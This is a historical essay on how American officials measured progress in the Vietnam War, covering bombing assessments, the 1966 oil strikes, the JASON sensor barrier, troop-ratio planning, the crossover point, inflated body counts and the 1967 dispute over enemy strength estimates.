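In November the analysts wrote, "We now think that we were wrong." They had credited armed reconnaissance with every moving target hit in the North, but pilots attacking rail yards and docks had made many of those hits, and by that summer they were making half. The corrected figures were 368 hits per 1,000 armed reconnaissance sorties in spring and 315 in summer, and they varied mostly with the weather.

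Reports of truck losses came from pilots in fast aircraft under fire. The Defense Intelligence Agency discounted these reports, counting as lost three-quarters of the trucks reported destroyed and a quarter of those reported damaged. By that rule, North Vietnam lost 6,793 trucks between January 1966 and June 1967. It also imported 6,841, so its stock rose from 11,696 to 11,744.

The estimate for freight cars was much worse. Analysts started with 1,740, subtracted 1,029 destroyed and added 109 identified replacements, which should have left about 820. Aerial photographs of the whole railway system in June 1967 showed between 2,000 and 2,300.

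### The oil strikes of 1966

The bombing of North Vietnam's oil storage tested whether anyone could predict what bombing would achieve. The country had no oil fields or refineries, and 97 percent of its storage capacity was at 13 sites, nine of which were still off limits to American pilots. In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs said that no other single target system would do more damage to the North's ability to move supplies, and they rated its capacity to recover as "very poor". Rostow, who had become Johnson's national security adviser, pointed to what attacks on oil had done to Germany in the Second World War.

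The intelligence agencies were less hopeful. *Possible Effects of a Proposed US Course of Action on DRV Capability*, a February 1966 estimate, assessed North Vietnam's physical capability but not its will. It concluded that heavier bombing, including attacks on oil targets, would not stop Hanoi from supporting a higher level of fighting that year. On 8 June the CIA wrote that destroying the bulk oil storage would not "in itself preclude" Hanoi's support for essential war activities. The Senate staff thought the agencies had nevertheless tended to adjust their estimates as pressure for more bombing grew.

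McNamara had resisted the strikes on North Vietnam's oil storage for months before he recommended them. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, urged Johnson to reconsider, and bad weather and a press leak caused further delays. American aircraft attacked on 29 June 1966. By the end of July they had destroyed 70 percent of the large bulk oil storage the Joint Chiefs had targeted, and total capacity had fallen from about 185,000 tons to 75,000.

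The flow of men and supplies down the trail did not decrease. North Vietnam had been storing fuel in drums and small buried tanks since the summer of 1965. Tankers now anchored off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, usually at night. By the end of the year American analysts estimated the North's storage capacity at 84,000 to 94,000 tons, somewhat more than in July. Trucks in Laos used less than 5 percent of the North's petroleum, so even a serious shortage might not have affected them. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that there was no evidence of a shortage. Ho Chi Minh also used the attacks to get more aid from China and the Soviet Union.

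Throughout the summer of 1966, the Defense Intelligence Agency reported the share of oil storage destroyed without comparing what remained with what the North needed. McNamara complained to the Air Force and the Navy about the gap between their forecasts and the results. In January 1967 he told senators that the North's oil imports were about as high as they would have been if American pilots had never hit the Haiphong docks.

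The Chiefs had clearly been wrong about storage. They could still argue that the strikes came too late, after months of press speculation had warned Hanoi. Washington had also refused Sharp permission to attack the ships and harbour equipment that brought the oil in. But the forecast that persuaded McNamara had been about storage, and the Pentagon Papers describe the strikes as the last major escalation of the air war that he recommended.

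### The JASON study and the sensor barrier

During the oil strikes, 47 scientists studied the war for McNamara. Four government advisers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the chemist George Kistiakowsky, had offered to organize the group. It worked through JASON, a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that recruited academics for Pentagon studies. Beginning on 13 June 1966, the scientists met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, for ten days of briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. They therefore relied largely on classified government information. They delivered four reports at the end of August.

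JASON scientists concluded in 1966 that, as of July, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country that passed on Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the forces in the South needed so little that a small part of its transport network could carry it. Damage had reached about $86 million, while aid from North Vietnam's allies in 1965 alone had been worth between $250 million and $400 million. The scientists thought that lifting the restrictions on targets would probably not change the result.

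The scientists also criticized officials for still assuming, as they had under graduated pressure, that enough damage would make Hanoi give in. Intelligence reports detailed the damage but not its effect on Hanoi's ability or will to fight. The scientists found "no firm basis for determining if there is any feasible level of effort" that would succeed.

Their case was stronger on supplies than on will, because they could compare the tonnage needed with the capacity available. Their only evidence on will was the absence of any visible change and historical research showing that attacks on a society tend to unite it. George Carver of the CIA, commenting on McNamara's similar conclusions in October, agreed that more raids on roads would achieve little, but thought that closing Haiphong and continuously cutting the railways to China could still have a significant impact.

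The scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors as an alternative. McNamara had asked them to consider the idea, which Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had sent to McNaughton in January. Aircraft would scatter tiny mines over a strip about 100 kilometres long and 5 wide, across the trails near the border between the two Vietnams. When a soldier set one off, acoustic sensors would detect the explosion. Along the roads in Laos, sensors about every mile would listen for trucks. Patrol aircraft would monitor the signals around the clock and call in strike aircraft with cluster bombs. Other aircraft would replace the mines.

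The scientists estimated that the system would use 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month and cost about $800 million a year. They expected the enemy to clear mines, fool the sensors and lure aircraft into ambushes, so the United States would have to keep improving the barrier. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether it worked, because existing estimates of infiltration were unreliable.

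Sharp had dismissed an earlier version, saying it would take seven or eight American divisions and up to four years. McNamara went ahead anyway and in September appointed Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird to run the project. The anti-truck system in Laos began operating on 1 December 1967. Aircraft relayed the sensor signals to a centre in Thailand, where staff used computers to estimate each convoy's speed and direction and recommended strikes.

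In the first five weeks the centre made 1,431 recommendations. Aircrews checked 712 of them and found trucks in 127 cases. The share they confirmed fell from 39 percent in the first two weeks to 7 percent in the last. Aircrews probably missed some real convoys, but nobody knew how many.

Systems Analysis still thought the results promising. According to Thayer's collection, strikes guided by the system destroyed or damaged 0.82 trucks per sortie, compared with 0.04 for all attack sorties in Laos earlier in the year. Pacific Command objected that most of those earlier sorties had been against guns, supply dumps and road junctions. When it counted only sorties against trucks, it got about 0.8 without any sensors, which removed almost all of the system's apparent advantage. The analysts had admitted to the same kind of mistake in November.

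### The argument over bombing near Hanoi

In October 1966 McNamara recommended holding the bombing at its current level of about 12,000 attack sorties a month. In a memorandum drafted in November, his staff explained why more sorties would achieve little. The bombing had forced the enemy to travel at night and tied down about 300,000 workers on repairs. Both effects had already appeared at a much lower level of bombing, and extra raids did not add to them. Only the number of vehicles destroyed kept rising with the number of sorties, and these losses had no noticeable effect on the fighting in the South. Systems Analysis estimated that the increase Sharp wanted would lead to the loss of 230 aircraft and cost $1.1 billion in 1967, while doing negligible damage.

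The Chiefs replied that infiltration should instead be compared with what it would be without bombing, and that any assessment of stopping the bombing should count the Americans whom the extra men and supplies would kill. They were right that the flow of supplies could increase under bombing and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. However, they could have used the same argument to defend the campaign after almost any result, because nobody could observe the war without it. The analysts were estimating the effect of the next thousand sorties, which they could judge from what the last thousand had done. Johnson sided with McNamara in November.

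*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas 2009), the Chiefs' official history, concluded that by January 1967 the campaign showed no signs of breaking Hanoi's will or of appreciably slowing the flow south. That month, Sharp asked to destroy the North's industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong. The CIA compared an unlimited campaign with one confined to Laos and the narrow southern part of North Vietnam. According to the second volume of *The Air War in North Vietnam*, the agency found the unlimited campaign more promising and thought restricting the bombing would strengthen Hanoi's resolve. It did not expect the loss of the North's industry alone to bring Hanoi to negotiate, but thought a highly successful campaign might make its leaders reconsider in the long run.

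Johnson followed some of Sharp's advice. American aircraft hit the Thai Nguyen steel works in March 1967, Haiphong's power plants on 20 April and two fighter airfields soon afterwards. On 23 May the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program* (1967) reported that, after ten weeks of heavier bombing, the campaign had made "only limited progress" on two of its aims.

McNaughton argued for moving the raids south in a draft presidential memorandum that also took up Westmoreland's request for more troops. Planners had divided the North into numbered zones called route packages, from I in the far south to VI around Hanoi and Haiphong. McNaughton calculated that the loss rate in zone VI was more than six times that in the two southernmost zones. The CIA's *Evaluation of alternative programs for bombing North Vietnam* (1967) reported a similar pattern for January to April. Zones I to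 III accounted for about 70 percent of attack sorties but only 18 of the 80 aircraft lost. A sortie elsewhere in the North was therefore about eight times as likely to end in a loss.

The comparison measured the losses in raids near Hanoi but not the value of those raids. More than 95 percent of the trucks and boats that pilots claimed to have destroyed in 1967 were in the four southern zones, which supported McNaughton's argument. Sharp and the Chiefs thought that targets around Hanoi and Haiphong were worth the losses. The CIA expected that confining the bombing to the south would reduce pilot losses only in the short term. In July Johnson approved a programme that did not escalate the bombing much or confine it to the south.

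### The Stennis hearings

Senator John Stennis of Mississippi chaired the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, whose members wanted heavier bombing. In August 1967 the subcommittee questioned the commanders and then, on the 25th, McNamara. Johnson approved more targets as the hearings opened. The second volume of *The Air War in North Vietnam* covers the episode under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation".

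McNamara testified that the Chiefs had recommended strikes on 359 fixed targets and that the president had authorized 302 of them, about 85 percent. He concluded that political restrictions could not explain the disappointing results and that hitting the other 57 would not improve them. The forces in the South needed too few outside supplies for bombing to cut off the flow.

The commanders focused on the 57 targets Johnson had not approved, which included the port of Haiphong. They thought the port mattered far more than many of the small targets he had approved. They also objected that the percentage of targets approved did not reflect timing, since Johnson had released the targets over two and a half years while the North built one of the strongest air defences in the world. The subcommittee agreed with them and criticized McNamara's policy in its report. Neither side disputed the numbers.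 Whether the last 57 targets mattered depended on how much the North needed the facilities there and how easily it could replace them, the same question the oil strikes had raised.

Officials still disagreed in the same way in 1969, when Richard Nixon's new administration asked each agency for its view of the war. The command in Saigon, the Chiefs, the CIA and the Defense Secretary's office agreed that air strikes were destroying 12 to 14 percent of the trucks that observers saw in Laos and 20 to 35 percent of the supplies. The generals believed the enemy could not replace these losses. The civilians calculated that forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day and that Hanoi could send enough extra to cover them. The generals also reported that bombing had blocked two key roads 80 percent of the time, but the civilians answered that the enemy used less than 15 percent of the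 available road capacity.

The civilian argument is more convincing on supplies, because the analysts compared the supplies that got through with what communist forces in the South needed, but they relied on a low estimate of consumption. Those forces could often choose when to fight, and their need for ammunition varied accordingly.

### Later verdicts and the bombing of 1972

Many airmen blamed the campaign's failure on the restrictions placed on it. Sharp argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that civilians had kept the air forces from winning because they rationed targets and paused the campaign. On this view, gradualism had failed, but bombing had not been fairly tested.

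Mark Clodfelter, an Air Force officer and historian, disagreed in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989). He accepted that Johnson's fear of a wider war had restricted the bombing, but argued that air commanders had prepared to destroy an industrial economy and were instead fighting insurgents who needed few supplies. Robert Pape, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He thought that bombing coerces a government when it keeps that government's military strategy from working, and seldom when it only hurts civilians. Bombing could do little to stop guerrillas who could live largely off the countryside.

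For many airmen, the best evidence of what a heavy attack could have done in 1965 came from 1972. That spring North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Nixon resumed large-scale bombing of the North and mined Haiphong, and in December he sent B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days. Hanoi signed a peace agreement in January 1973.

Clodfelter and Pape thought the war had changed more than the bombing had. An army with tanks needs far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so the same damage to roads and ports hurt it much more. Clodfelter added that Nixon wanted less from Hanoi than Johnson had, and that Nixon's improved relations with China and the Soviet Union made heavy bombing less dangerous. The Senate staff had expected something similar in October 1972, before the December raids, predicting that the North would keep supplying its forces but might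 lose much of its ability to fight large conventional battles.

Historians working for the Air Force have been more positive. Thompson writes in *Gradualism on Trial* that he set out to write about one of the saddest parts of the service's history and gradually came to a more favourable view. Richard Hallion, then the U.S. Air Force's chief historian, credited the success in 1972 to "better doctrine, tactics, technology, and training". If he is right, that success depended partly on weapons and methods that pilots did not have in 1965, which weakens the claim that a heavy blow would have worked then.

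The dispute is also about what Hanoi conceded. The agreement of January 1973 closely resembled a draft the two sides had negotiated in October, before the December bombing. It let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and Hanoi's army took Saigon in April 1975.

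## Attrition, the crossover point and the body count

By the summer of 1965 the Viet Cong were breaking up South Vietnamese battalions, and four months of bombing the North had not stopped them. Westmoreland asked for American troops to take over the main fighting. He then waged a war of attrition, in which an army tries to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than the enemy can replace them. Planners first had to estimate how many troops would be enough. Later they relied heavily on reports of enemy dead to judge whether the enemy was running out of men.

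### Ten to one, or four to one

Military planners commonly held that a government needs about ten soldiers for every guerrilla, because it has to guard every town and bridge while the guerrillas choose where to strike. In July 1965 McNamara recommended a force of 175,000 American troops in Vietnam by the end of the year. By the ten-to-one rule, that force would have offset 17,500 guerrillas, about as many as American intelligence later thought the Viet Cong could recruit in two months.

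In a mid-1965 draft published as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara conceded that the Americans were too few to matter under "the traditional 10-1 government-guerrilla formula". He argued that the enemy was starting to fight in large units, which American troops could find and attack more easily, so he compared battalions instead. South Vietnam had 141, and the Viet Cong had the equivalent of about as many. Westmoreland wanted 44 American and allied battalions, which McNamara counted as equal to 100 South Vietnamese ones. By that count, the ratio would improve from 1:1 to about 1.7:1.

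Westmoreland had arrived at the figure of 44 battalions, 34 of them American, in a few weeks in June. When asked whether they would be enough, he said no and could not predict how many he would eventually need, according to the historian Prados (2021).

On 2 July McNamara asked General Wheeler whether the United States could be sure of winning if it did everything it could. Wheeler gave the question to a small group under his assistant, Major General Andrew Goodpaster. McNaughton sent Goodpaster a list of suggestions, which the Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments* reproduces in full. He defined winning as "demonstrating to the VC that they cannot win", provided this led to a settlement in which Saigon governed most of the country. He wanted assurance of "better than 75% (whatever that means)". He warned that an American build-up might bring more North Vietnamese regulars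 south, and that the ten-to-one problem would remain if the enemy could overrun a town and vanish before American troops arrived. He also asked the group to show how much weaker its conclusions would be if its main assumptions were wrong.

Goodpaster's group answered on 14 July that "there appears to be no reason we cannot win", if the United States had the will and showed it in its operations, but gave no probability of winning. They assumed that a four-to-one superiority would make victory in battle highly likely, and that the enemy could attack with at most five battalions at a time in each of South Vietnam's four military zones, four in one place and one in another. They multiplied the enemy battalions by four, added troops to guard bases, and concluded that the United States needed 35 more battalions to cover the whole country, or seven if it stayed out of the zones around and south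 of Saigon.

At a ratio of four allied battalions to one enemy battalion, one more enemy battalion in each zone would have raised the requirement by 16 allied battalions. The Pentagon Papers historians noted that the result was sensitive to infiltration and recruitment, and that the group had hardly analysed either. They thought the group would have had to reach a pessimistic answer if it had taken McNaughton's cautious assumptions seriously.

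The group's reasoning about supplies had a similar weakness. The Viet Cong needed only about 10 tons a day from outside and a North Vietnamese division about 12, but the planners expected heavy fighting to raise this to 125 tons for the Viet Cong and 100 for each division. They hoped bombing would cut the flow from about 8,000 tons a day to 1,500, and that constant combat would exhaust what still got through. Prados calls this a tall order. The planners thought Hanoi could have perhaps three divisions in the South by the end of the year. By their own figures, those divisions and the Viet Cong would have used 425 tons a day in heavy fighting, well below the 1,500 tons still getting through.

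### The July decision

The calculation came too late to determine the size of the force. McNamara's draft of 1 July already recommended 44 battalions. He flew to Saigon on 16 July to hear what Westmoreland needed, and the next day his deputy, Cyrus Vance, cabled that Johnson had approved the 34 American battalions. McNamara's formal memorandum is dated 20 July, three days after the cable.

In that memorandum he asked for 175,000 men in 1965 and perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966. He estimated that about 500 Americans a month might be dying by the end of 1965. He expected the troops to prevent defeat, but he said they could beat the enemy's large units and still not win, because this might simply drive the Viet Cong "back into the trees" to fight as guerrillas again. American troops would then be of limited value, and the ten-to-one rule would apply.

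Ball argued against the commitment at the White House on 21 July. He expected a long war that the United States could not win, and he preferred to accept the loss of South Vietnam. Johnson approved the 175,000 troops and postponed a decision on the second 100,000. He refused to call up the reserves, a decision the historians attribute mostly to politics. On 28 July he told the press that American strength would rise to 125,000 and that more troops would follow as needed.

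Westmoreland's three-phase plan was to halt the losing trend by the end of 1965, take the offensive in the first half of 1966, and destroy what remained of the enemy over the following year to eighteen months. The schedule assumed that allied forces would grow faster than the enemy's. On 23 November he reported that the enemy was adding fifteen battalions a quarter, while he was due to add about seven American ones.

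| Date | Allied battalions for each enemy battalion |
|---|---|
| November 1965, as planned | 3.2 |
| November 1965, actual | 2.8 |
| End of 1965, forecast | 2.5 |
| End of 1966, forecast, with the planned reinforcements | 2.1 |

At each step in the forecast, the ratio moved further from the four to one that the Joint Staff group had wanted, even with another 100,000 Americans. McNaughton had foreseen this in July. Hanoi decided the size of its own forces, which made up one side of the ratio.

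McNamara now recommended about 400,000 troops by the end of 1966 and warned that he might need 200,000 more in 1967. He thought the odds were about even that the enemy would match the increase, leaving the United States in a "military standoff at a much higher level". On 18 December Johnson asked him whether this meant that no military effort could guarantee victory. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic."

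### The Honolulu goals

In February 1966 Johnson met the South Vietnamese leaders in Honolulu, mainly to promote social and economic reform. Military staffs had been working there since mid-January. McNamara returned with orders to plan for 102 American and allied battalions and 429,000 American troops by the end of the year.

McNamara and Rusk also gave Westmoreland a list of goals for 1966. He was to bring more of the population into secure areas, deny more base areas to the Viet Cong, pacify selected districts, and wear down enemy forces "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". Daddis, an Army officer, argues in his history dissertation that Westmoreland read the list as a sequence in which attrition came first, because his troops would have to break the enemy's large units before anyone could protect the villages.

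Two weeks earlier McNamara had passed on Westmoreland's forecast that, with the reinforcements, enemy forces would level off at a little over 150 battalions and the South Vietnamese government would control about half the population. The predicted enemy strength was well above the 110 battalions American intelligence had counted in November. To shrink the enemy force, the Americans had to make its losses exceed its gains.

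### The crossover point

MACV called the moment when that happened the crossover point. If S is the enemy's strength at the start of a month, R the men he recruits in the South, I the men who infiltrate from the North, and L the men he loses for good, then

next month's S = S + R + I − L

The crossover point comes when L is greater than R + I. From then on, in theory, the enemy gets weaker every month.

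On 27 April 1967 Westmoreland told Johnson at the White House that the Americans appeared to have reached the crossover point in March, except in the two northernmost provinces. This was a large exception, because those provinces were the closest to North Vietnam and Hanoi could reinforce its troops there most easily. The CIA (1967) similarly thought in May that the Communists could keep up their overall strength for another year but were unlikely to add much to it, except in the north, where the supply of men seemed plentiful.

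MACV's figures for the whole of 1967, which Thayer reprints from a Systems Analysis article of January 1968, seem at first to support Westmoreland. The command estimated that the enemy began the year with 283,900 men, recruited 42,000 and received 80,000 from the North. It put his losses at 142,600. Of these, 88,100 were bodies that troops had reported, and 30,900 were men presumed to have died of wounds or been disabled by them. The rest were defectors and prisoners. In an average month, then:

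283,900 + 3,500 + 6,700 − 11,900 = 282,200

The enemy lost about 1,700 more men a month than they gained, or 20,600 over the year. Even if every figure was right, it would have taken almost seven years at that rate to cut the enemy force in half.

Small errors in MACV's figures were enough to remove the margin. The table shows how large the error in each figure would have to be, if the others were correct, for the enemy to break even.

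| Figure for 1967 | MACV's estimate | Break-even value | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits in the South | 42,000 | 62,600 | 49 percent too low |
| Infiltrators from the North | 80,000 | 100,600 | 26 percent too low |
| Enemy dead reported | 88,100 | about 72,800 | 17 percent too high |

The percentages are shares of MACV's estimate. The last row allows for presumed deaths from wounds, which MACV calculated from the body count. If all three estimates were off by 10 percent in MACV's favor, the enemy force was growing.

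Errors of that size were likely. The figure for infiltrators was double the total of 40,000 for the first half of the year. MACV had assumed 7,000 recruits a month in both 1965 and 1966, then halved the number for 1967. If it had cut the estimate by a quarter instead, to 5,250 a month, the crossover point would have disappeared.

MACV's figures also contradicted each other. By the formula, enemy strength should have fallen by 20,600 in 1967. In MACV's order of battle, the official estimate of enemy units and numbers, it fell by 59,300, to 224,600, leaving 38,700 men unaccounted for. Thayer's analysts found a similar gap when they used their own estimate of losses, and admitted they knew too little to say which number was wrong.

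The starting strength was in dispute because the CIA believed MACV was leaving out large numbers of irregulars. If soldiers killed a village militiaman who was not in the order of battle, MACV subtracted him from a total that had never included him. The formula also treats L as something the Americans decide, although the enemy could often choose whether to fight.

### How the dead were counted

Whoever held the ground after a fight, usually the leader of a platoon or company, radioed a body count to his battalion. The count then went up through brigade and division to MACV. Officers were supposed to report only bodies that their men had counted.

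In November 1967 Systems Analysis listed the reasons why troops often could not count the enemy dead. The enemy tried hard to carry his dead away, jungle and swamp hid bodies, snipers made searching dangerous, and artillery and aircraft killed men in places no American would reach. These problems would make an honest count too low. But the analysts also wrote that when a count made a battle look bad, the pressure to estimate, and perhaps exaggerate, was very strong.

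Estimates became especially important when most of the firepower came from a distance. During Operation Attleboro in November 1966, American brigades hunted a Viet Cong division northwest of Saigon. On November 6, artillery and B-52s struck suspected enemy positions. Daddis writes that the Americans had one man killed and 23 wounded, and estimated enemy casualties at 170.

Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, defends such figures, arguing that artillery and bombing accounted for more of the count than small patrols did, and that officers assessed those strikes more carefully and conservatively. Officers who could inspect the target may have been this careful, but the argument is hard to apply to the places Systems Analysis described, where nobody could count the bodies.

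MACV's estimate of enemy losses also included men whom nobody had seen. In an average week of 1966, units reported 1,070 enemy dead. MACV added 535 on the assumption that, for every two bodies, one more man had died of wounds or been disabled by them. It also added 185 captured and 490 defectors and deserters, assuming that one man had gone home unrecorded for every man who surrendered to Saigon. The total was 2,280 a week.

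Early in 1967 intelligence officers meeting at Pacific Command revised the rules for estimating enemy losses. They lowered the allowance for wounds from 0.5 to 0.35 for each body. The 185 captives had included everyone troops detained, among them criminals and innocent civilians, so the officers counted only the 40 or so a week who reached prisoner-of-war camps. They also stopped counting unrecorded deserters. These changes reduced the estimate for the same year's fighting to 1,730 men a week, a drop of 28,600 a year, without any new information from the battlefield. The reduction was larger than the margin by which the enemy passed the crossover point in 1967.

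The numbers had lost most of these qualifications by the time they reached the public. In the news report *Heavy Fighting Ahead* (1966), General Wheeler said that more than 13,000 Communists had died so far that year and that the total would pass the 35,000 of 1965 if the rate continued, but he cautioned that the enemy still had more than 200,000 men in field units and armed guerrilla bands.

### Civilians in the count

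Viet Cong guerrillas often wore the same clothes as farmers and lived among them, so soldiers had to decide whether a dead person had been an enemy. In free-fire zones, where troops could shoot without further permission, they commonly assumed that anyone they killed was an enemy. Philip Caputo, a former Marine lieutenant, recalled the rule of thumb in his memoir *A Rumor of War* (1977): "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC."

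On 16 March 1968 American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai, most of them women, children and old men. Their headquarters reported 128 enemy killed and three weapons captured. The Army publicised the action as a success and Westmoreland sent his congratulations. Senior officers could have noticed that three weapons were very few for 128 dead guerrillas, but they had asked for body counts.

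Some civilians were included in the count without any such crime. Systems Analysis suggested that part of the gap between the official figures and the enemy's records came from villagers who died in the fighting after the Viet Cong had forced them to carry ammunition. Whether these porters count as enemy losses depends on the definition, but they were not soldiers whom Hanoi would have to replace.

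### How inflated the counts were

The best check on the body count came from captured enemy strength reports, mess accounts and notebooks in which units recorded their dead. In early 1967 MACV used 70 of these documents to work out what share of a unit died each month, then applied that rate to the whole enemy force. This gave about 58,000 dead for 1966, close to the official figure of 55,500.

Systems Analysis found that MACV had mistakenly treated every document as covering one month, when many covered longer periods. For example, one report listed 67 dead over six months in a unit of 596 men, and MACV had counted all 67 as one month's deaths. When the analysts divided by the correct number of months and used updated figures for enemy strength, the estimate fell to about 44,000, a fifth below the official count.

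In January 1968 they tried again with 84 documents. They estimated that 127,400 enemy had been killed from 1965 to 1967, 29 percent below the official count of 179,100. The medical records also suggested that far fewer wounded men died or became disabled than MACV assumed. In October they used 136 documents to extend the estimate to June 1968 and got 138,100 killed, about half the official number. This time they included reports from units that had lost nobody, which they had previously left out.

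Their estimates were not very reliable either. In January they had concluded from seven documents that 4.5 percent of guerrillas deserted every month. In October, twelve documents gave a rate of about 0.5 percent, which removed 98,400 deserters from the total. They also dropped 96,500 losses to disease because they could not substantiate them. Their estimate of all enemy losses from 1965 to 1967 fell from 386,000 to 140,000 in nine months. The documents are good evidence that the body count was too high, but they cannot show exactly by how much.

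Guenter Lewy, a political scientist, reported in *America in Vietnam* (1978) that Defense Department officials thought the body count should be cut by 30 percent. That would reduce the official total of 950,765 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974 to about 666,000. Askonas thinks the error at MACV's level was no more than 15 or 20 percent, and concludes that inaccurate counts were not the command's real problem. He may be right about the general picture of the war, but an error of 17 percent was enough to change the answer to whether the crossover point had been reached.

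Many Army generals also doubted the body count. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army general who had served in Vietnam and become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to the 173 Army generals who had held command posts there. About two-thirds replied, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of the respondents, 61 percent said the body count was often inflated, and 26 percent said it was accurate within reason. One called it "a fake – totally worthless". The survey measures opinion and cannot show how large the error was, but the respondents had run the system and had little reason to discredit it.

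### What a high count was worth

Officers usually commanded a unit in the field for only six to twelve months, and their superiors' evaluations affected their careers. Askonas points out that an officer could not build a village's trust in the government in that time, but he could look for the enemy and report how many he had killed. Superiors judged officers by the counts those officers reported themselves. In a 1970 Army War College study of professional standards, junior officers described being given quotas and being sent back to recount until they had enough bodies.

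A high count could also hide a failure. If a company lost twenty men and found five enemy bodies, its commander could turn a defeat on paper into a victory by estimating that the enemy had dragged away forty more. He might have been right, since the enemy did remove bodies, and his superiors could seldom prove otherwise.

The clearest case is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division conducted in the crowded Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, after Westmoreland had left Vietnam. The division's commander, Major General Julian Ewell, was known for his enthusiasm for body counts. His troops reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. The division explained that it had killed many of the enemy at night or from helicopters, when nobody could collect weapons, and that many guerrillas had carried none. Both things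 happened, but an Army inspector general later concluded that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

### More than 180 measures

Daddis found that, besides counting enemy dead, MACV tried to measure village security, the training of South Vietnamese troops and the results of its own operations, and that it kept revising its methods. He calls the familiar account, in which the Army relied on body counts because it could not measure progress by territory, an inaccurate simplification. Askonas, drawing on Daddis, counts more than 180 measures, which computers in Saigon processed day and night. Westmoreland knew that the body count had limits and did not depend on it alone.

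In this view, the problem was that nobody could say which measures mattered most. Daddis points out that in Normandy in 1944 the Allies could also count troops ashore, prisoners and enemy dead, but these all moved in the same direction as the front line. In Vietnam, enemy deaths could rise in a province while the government lost villages there, and MACV had no agreed way of deciding which measure to rely on. Askonas thinks only a clearer strategy could have provided a way to decide.

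This corrects the familiar account of headquarters more than that of the field. A staff officer in Saigon might study dozens of indicators, but a battalion commander knew his general would ask about the body count. Attrition also took priority in practice among the Honolulu goals, because Westmoreland treated it as what made the others possible.

In the delta in 1969, the body count openly conflicted with assessments of pacification. Pacification officials were furious at Speedy Express, which they believed had undone years of their work. By the body count, though, it was one of the most successful operations of the war, and Westmoreland's successor, General Creighton Abrams, gave Ewell a larger command.

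## The dispute over how many enemy there were

The crossover calculation started from the number of enemy already in South Vietnam, and in 1967 the CIA and MACV disagreed about that number by about 200,000. In May MACV's order of battle listed 292,000, while the CIA told the State Department that the true total was probably about 500,000. Most of the difference was in the count of village guerrillas and militia.

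### Who counted as the enemy

American analysts sorted the enemy into five groups. The regulars were North Vietnamese Army units and the Viet Cong's full-time battalions. Administrative troops supplied and supported them. Guerrillas, organised in squads and platoons, carried out raids and sabotage, sometimes well away from their own villages. Political cadres governed the areas the Communists held, and kept up morale and recruitment there.

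The fifth group, the self-defence militia, was the hardest to classify. In its special national intelligence estimate that November, the CIA (1967) described the militia's members as mostly unarmed part-timers of all ages, many of them women. They built bunkers, warned of approaching troops and defended their villages. A secret branch in government-held areas mainly gathered intelligence. Analysts grouped the militia and its secret branch with the Assault Youth, who carried supplies full-time, often near battlefields, and by 1967 called all three "irregulars".

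That summer analysts estimated that there were 120,000 irregulars and 90,000 political cadres. Leaving both groups out of the total lowered it by 210,000 with no change in the enemy's actual strength.

### Adams and the captured documents

Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, began studying Viet Cong manpower in August 1965. MACV then listed 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars, a term that then covered both guerrillas and militia. George Allen, a colleague of Adams, said his own team had produced this figure in Saigon in early 1962 as a "guesstimate". By the autumn of 1967 MACV was giving the figure as 112,760, which looked like the result of a count, but it had not changed the number in a year and a half.

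Adams set out the history of the figure in the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), a memorandum he wrote that November. He said that from early 1962 to September 1966 no American agency had researched the number of irregulars, although troops had been capturing many enemy documents since late 1965. In September 1966 he used those documents to argue that MACV should at least double its figure. A longer study, with 83 footnotes, put the irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000. The CIA did not publish it, saying that MACV was about to publish its own. Soon afterwards translators released a captured document in which the Viet Cong put their irregular strength in early 1966 at 330,000.

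Adams came to believe that the enemy numbered about 600,000 in all. Few of his colleagues put the number that high, but Ford shows that most of them thought MACV's total much too low. George Carver, CIA director Richard Helms's special assistant for Vietnam, wrote in January 1967 that the total "should be raised, perhaps doubled". Ford, who later knew Adams, considers Adams's research groundbreaking but says that Adams hurt his case by overstating it.

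Some of MACV's intelligence officers agreed with the CIA. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the command's order of battle section, told Allen in July 1967 that he shared the estimate of 500,000. He said he could not accept it officially because the command's position was that the total must stay within 300,000.

### The ceiling of 300,000

In June 1967 the intelligence agencies began drafting a national estimate of enemy strength, with Adams's figures in the first version, but they could not agree on it. The CIA's *SNIE 14.3-1-67* (1967), an interim estimate, gave numbers only for the regulars. Helms told the agencies that their dispute was "the most important disagreement about the war".

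MACV accepted that militia belonged in the order of battle until Major General Phillip Davidson took over as Westmoreland's intelligence chief. In *Interview I*, an oral history for Johnson's presidential library, Adams (1984) recalled that the command began arguing for removing the militia virtually the day Davidson's predecessor left.

General Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, explained the reason in a cable to General Wheeler on 20 August. Counting the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, but MACV had been telling the press it was about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," Abrams wrote. He warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion as to the meaning of the increase". Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, warned Carver that a larger figure would widen the "credibility gap",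 the public's growing distrust of official statements about the war.

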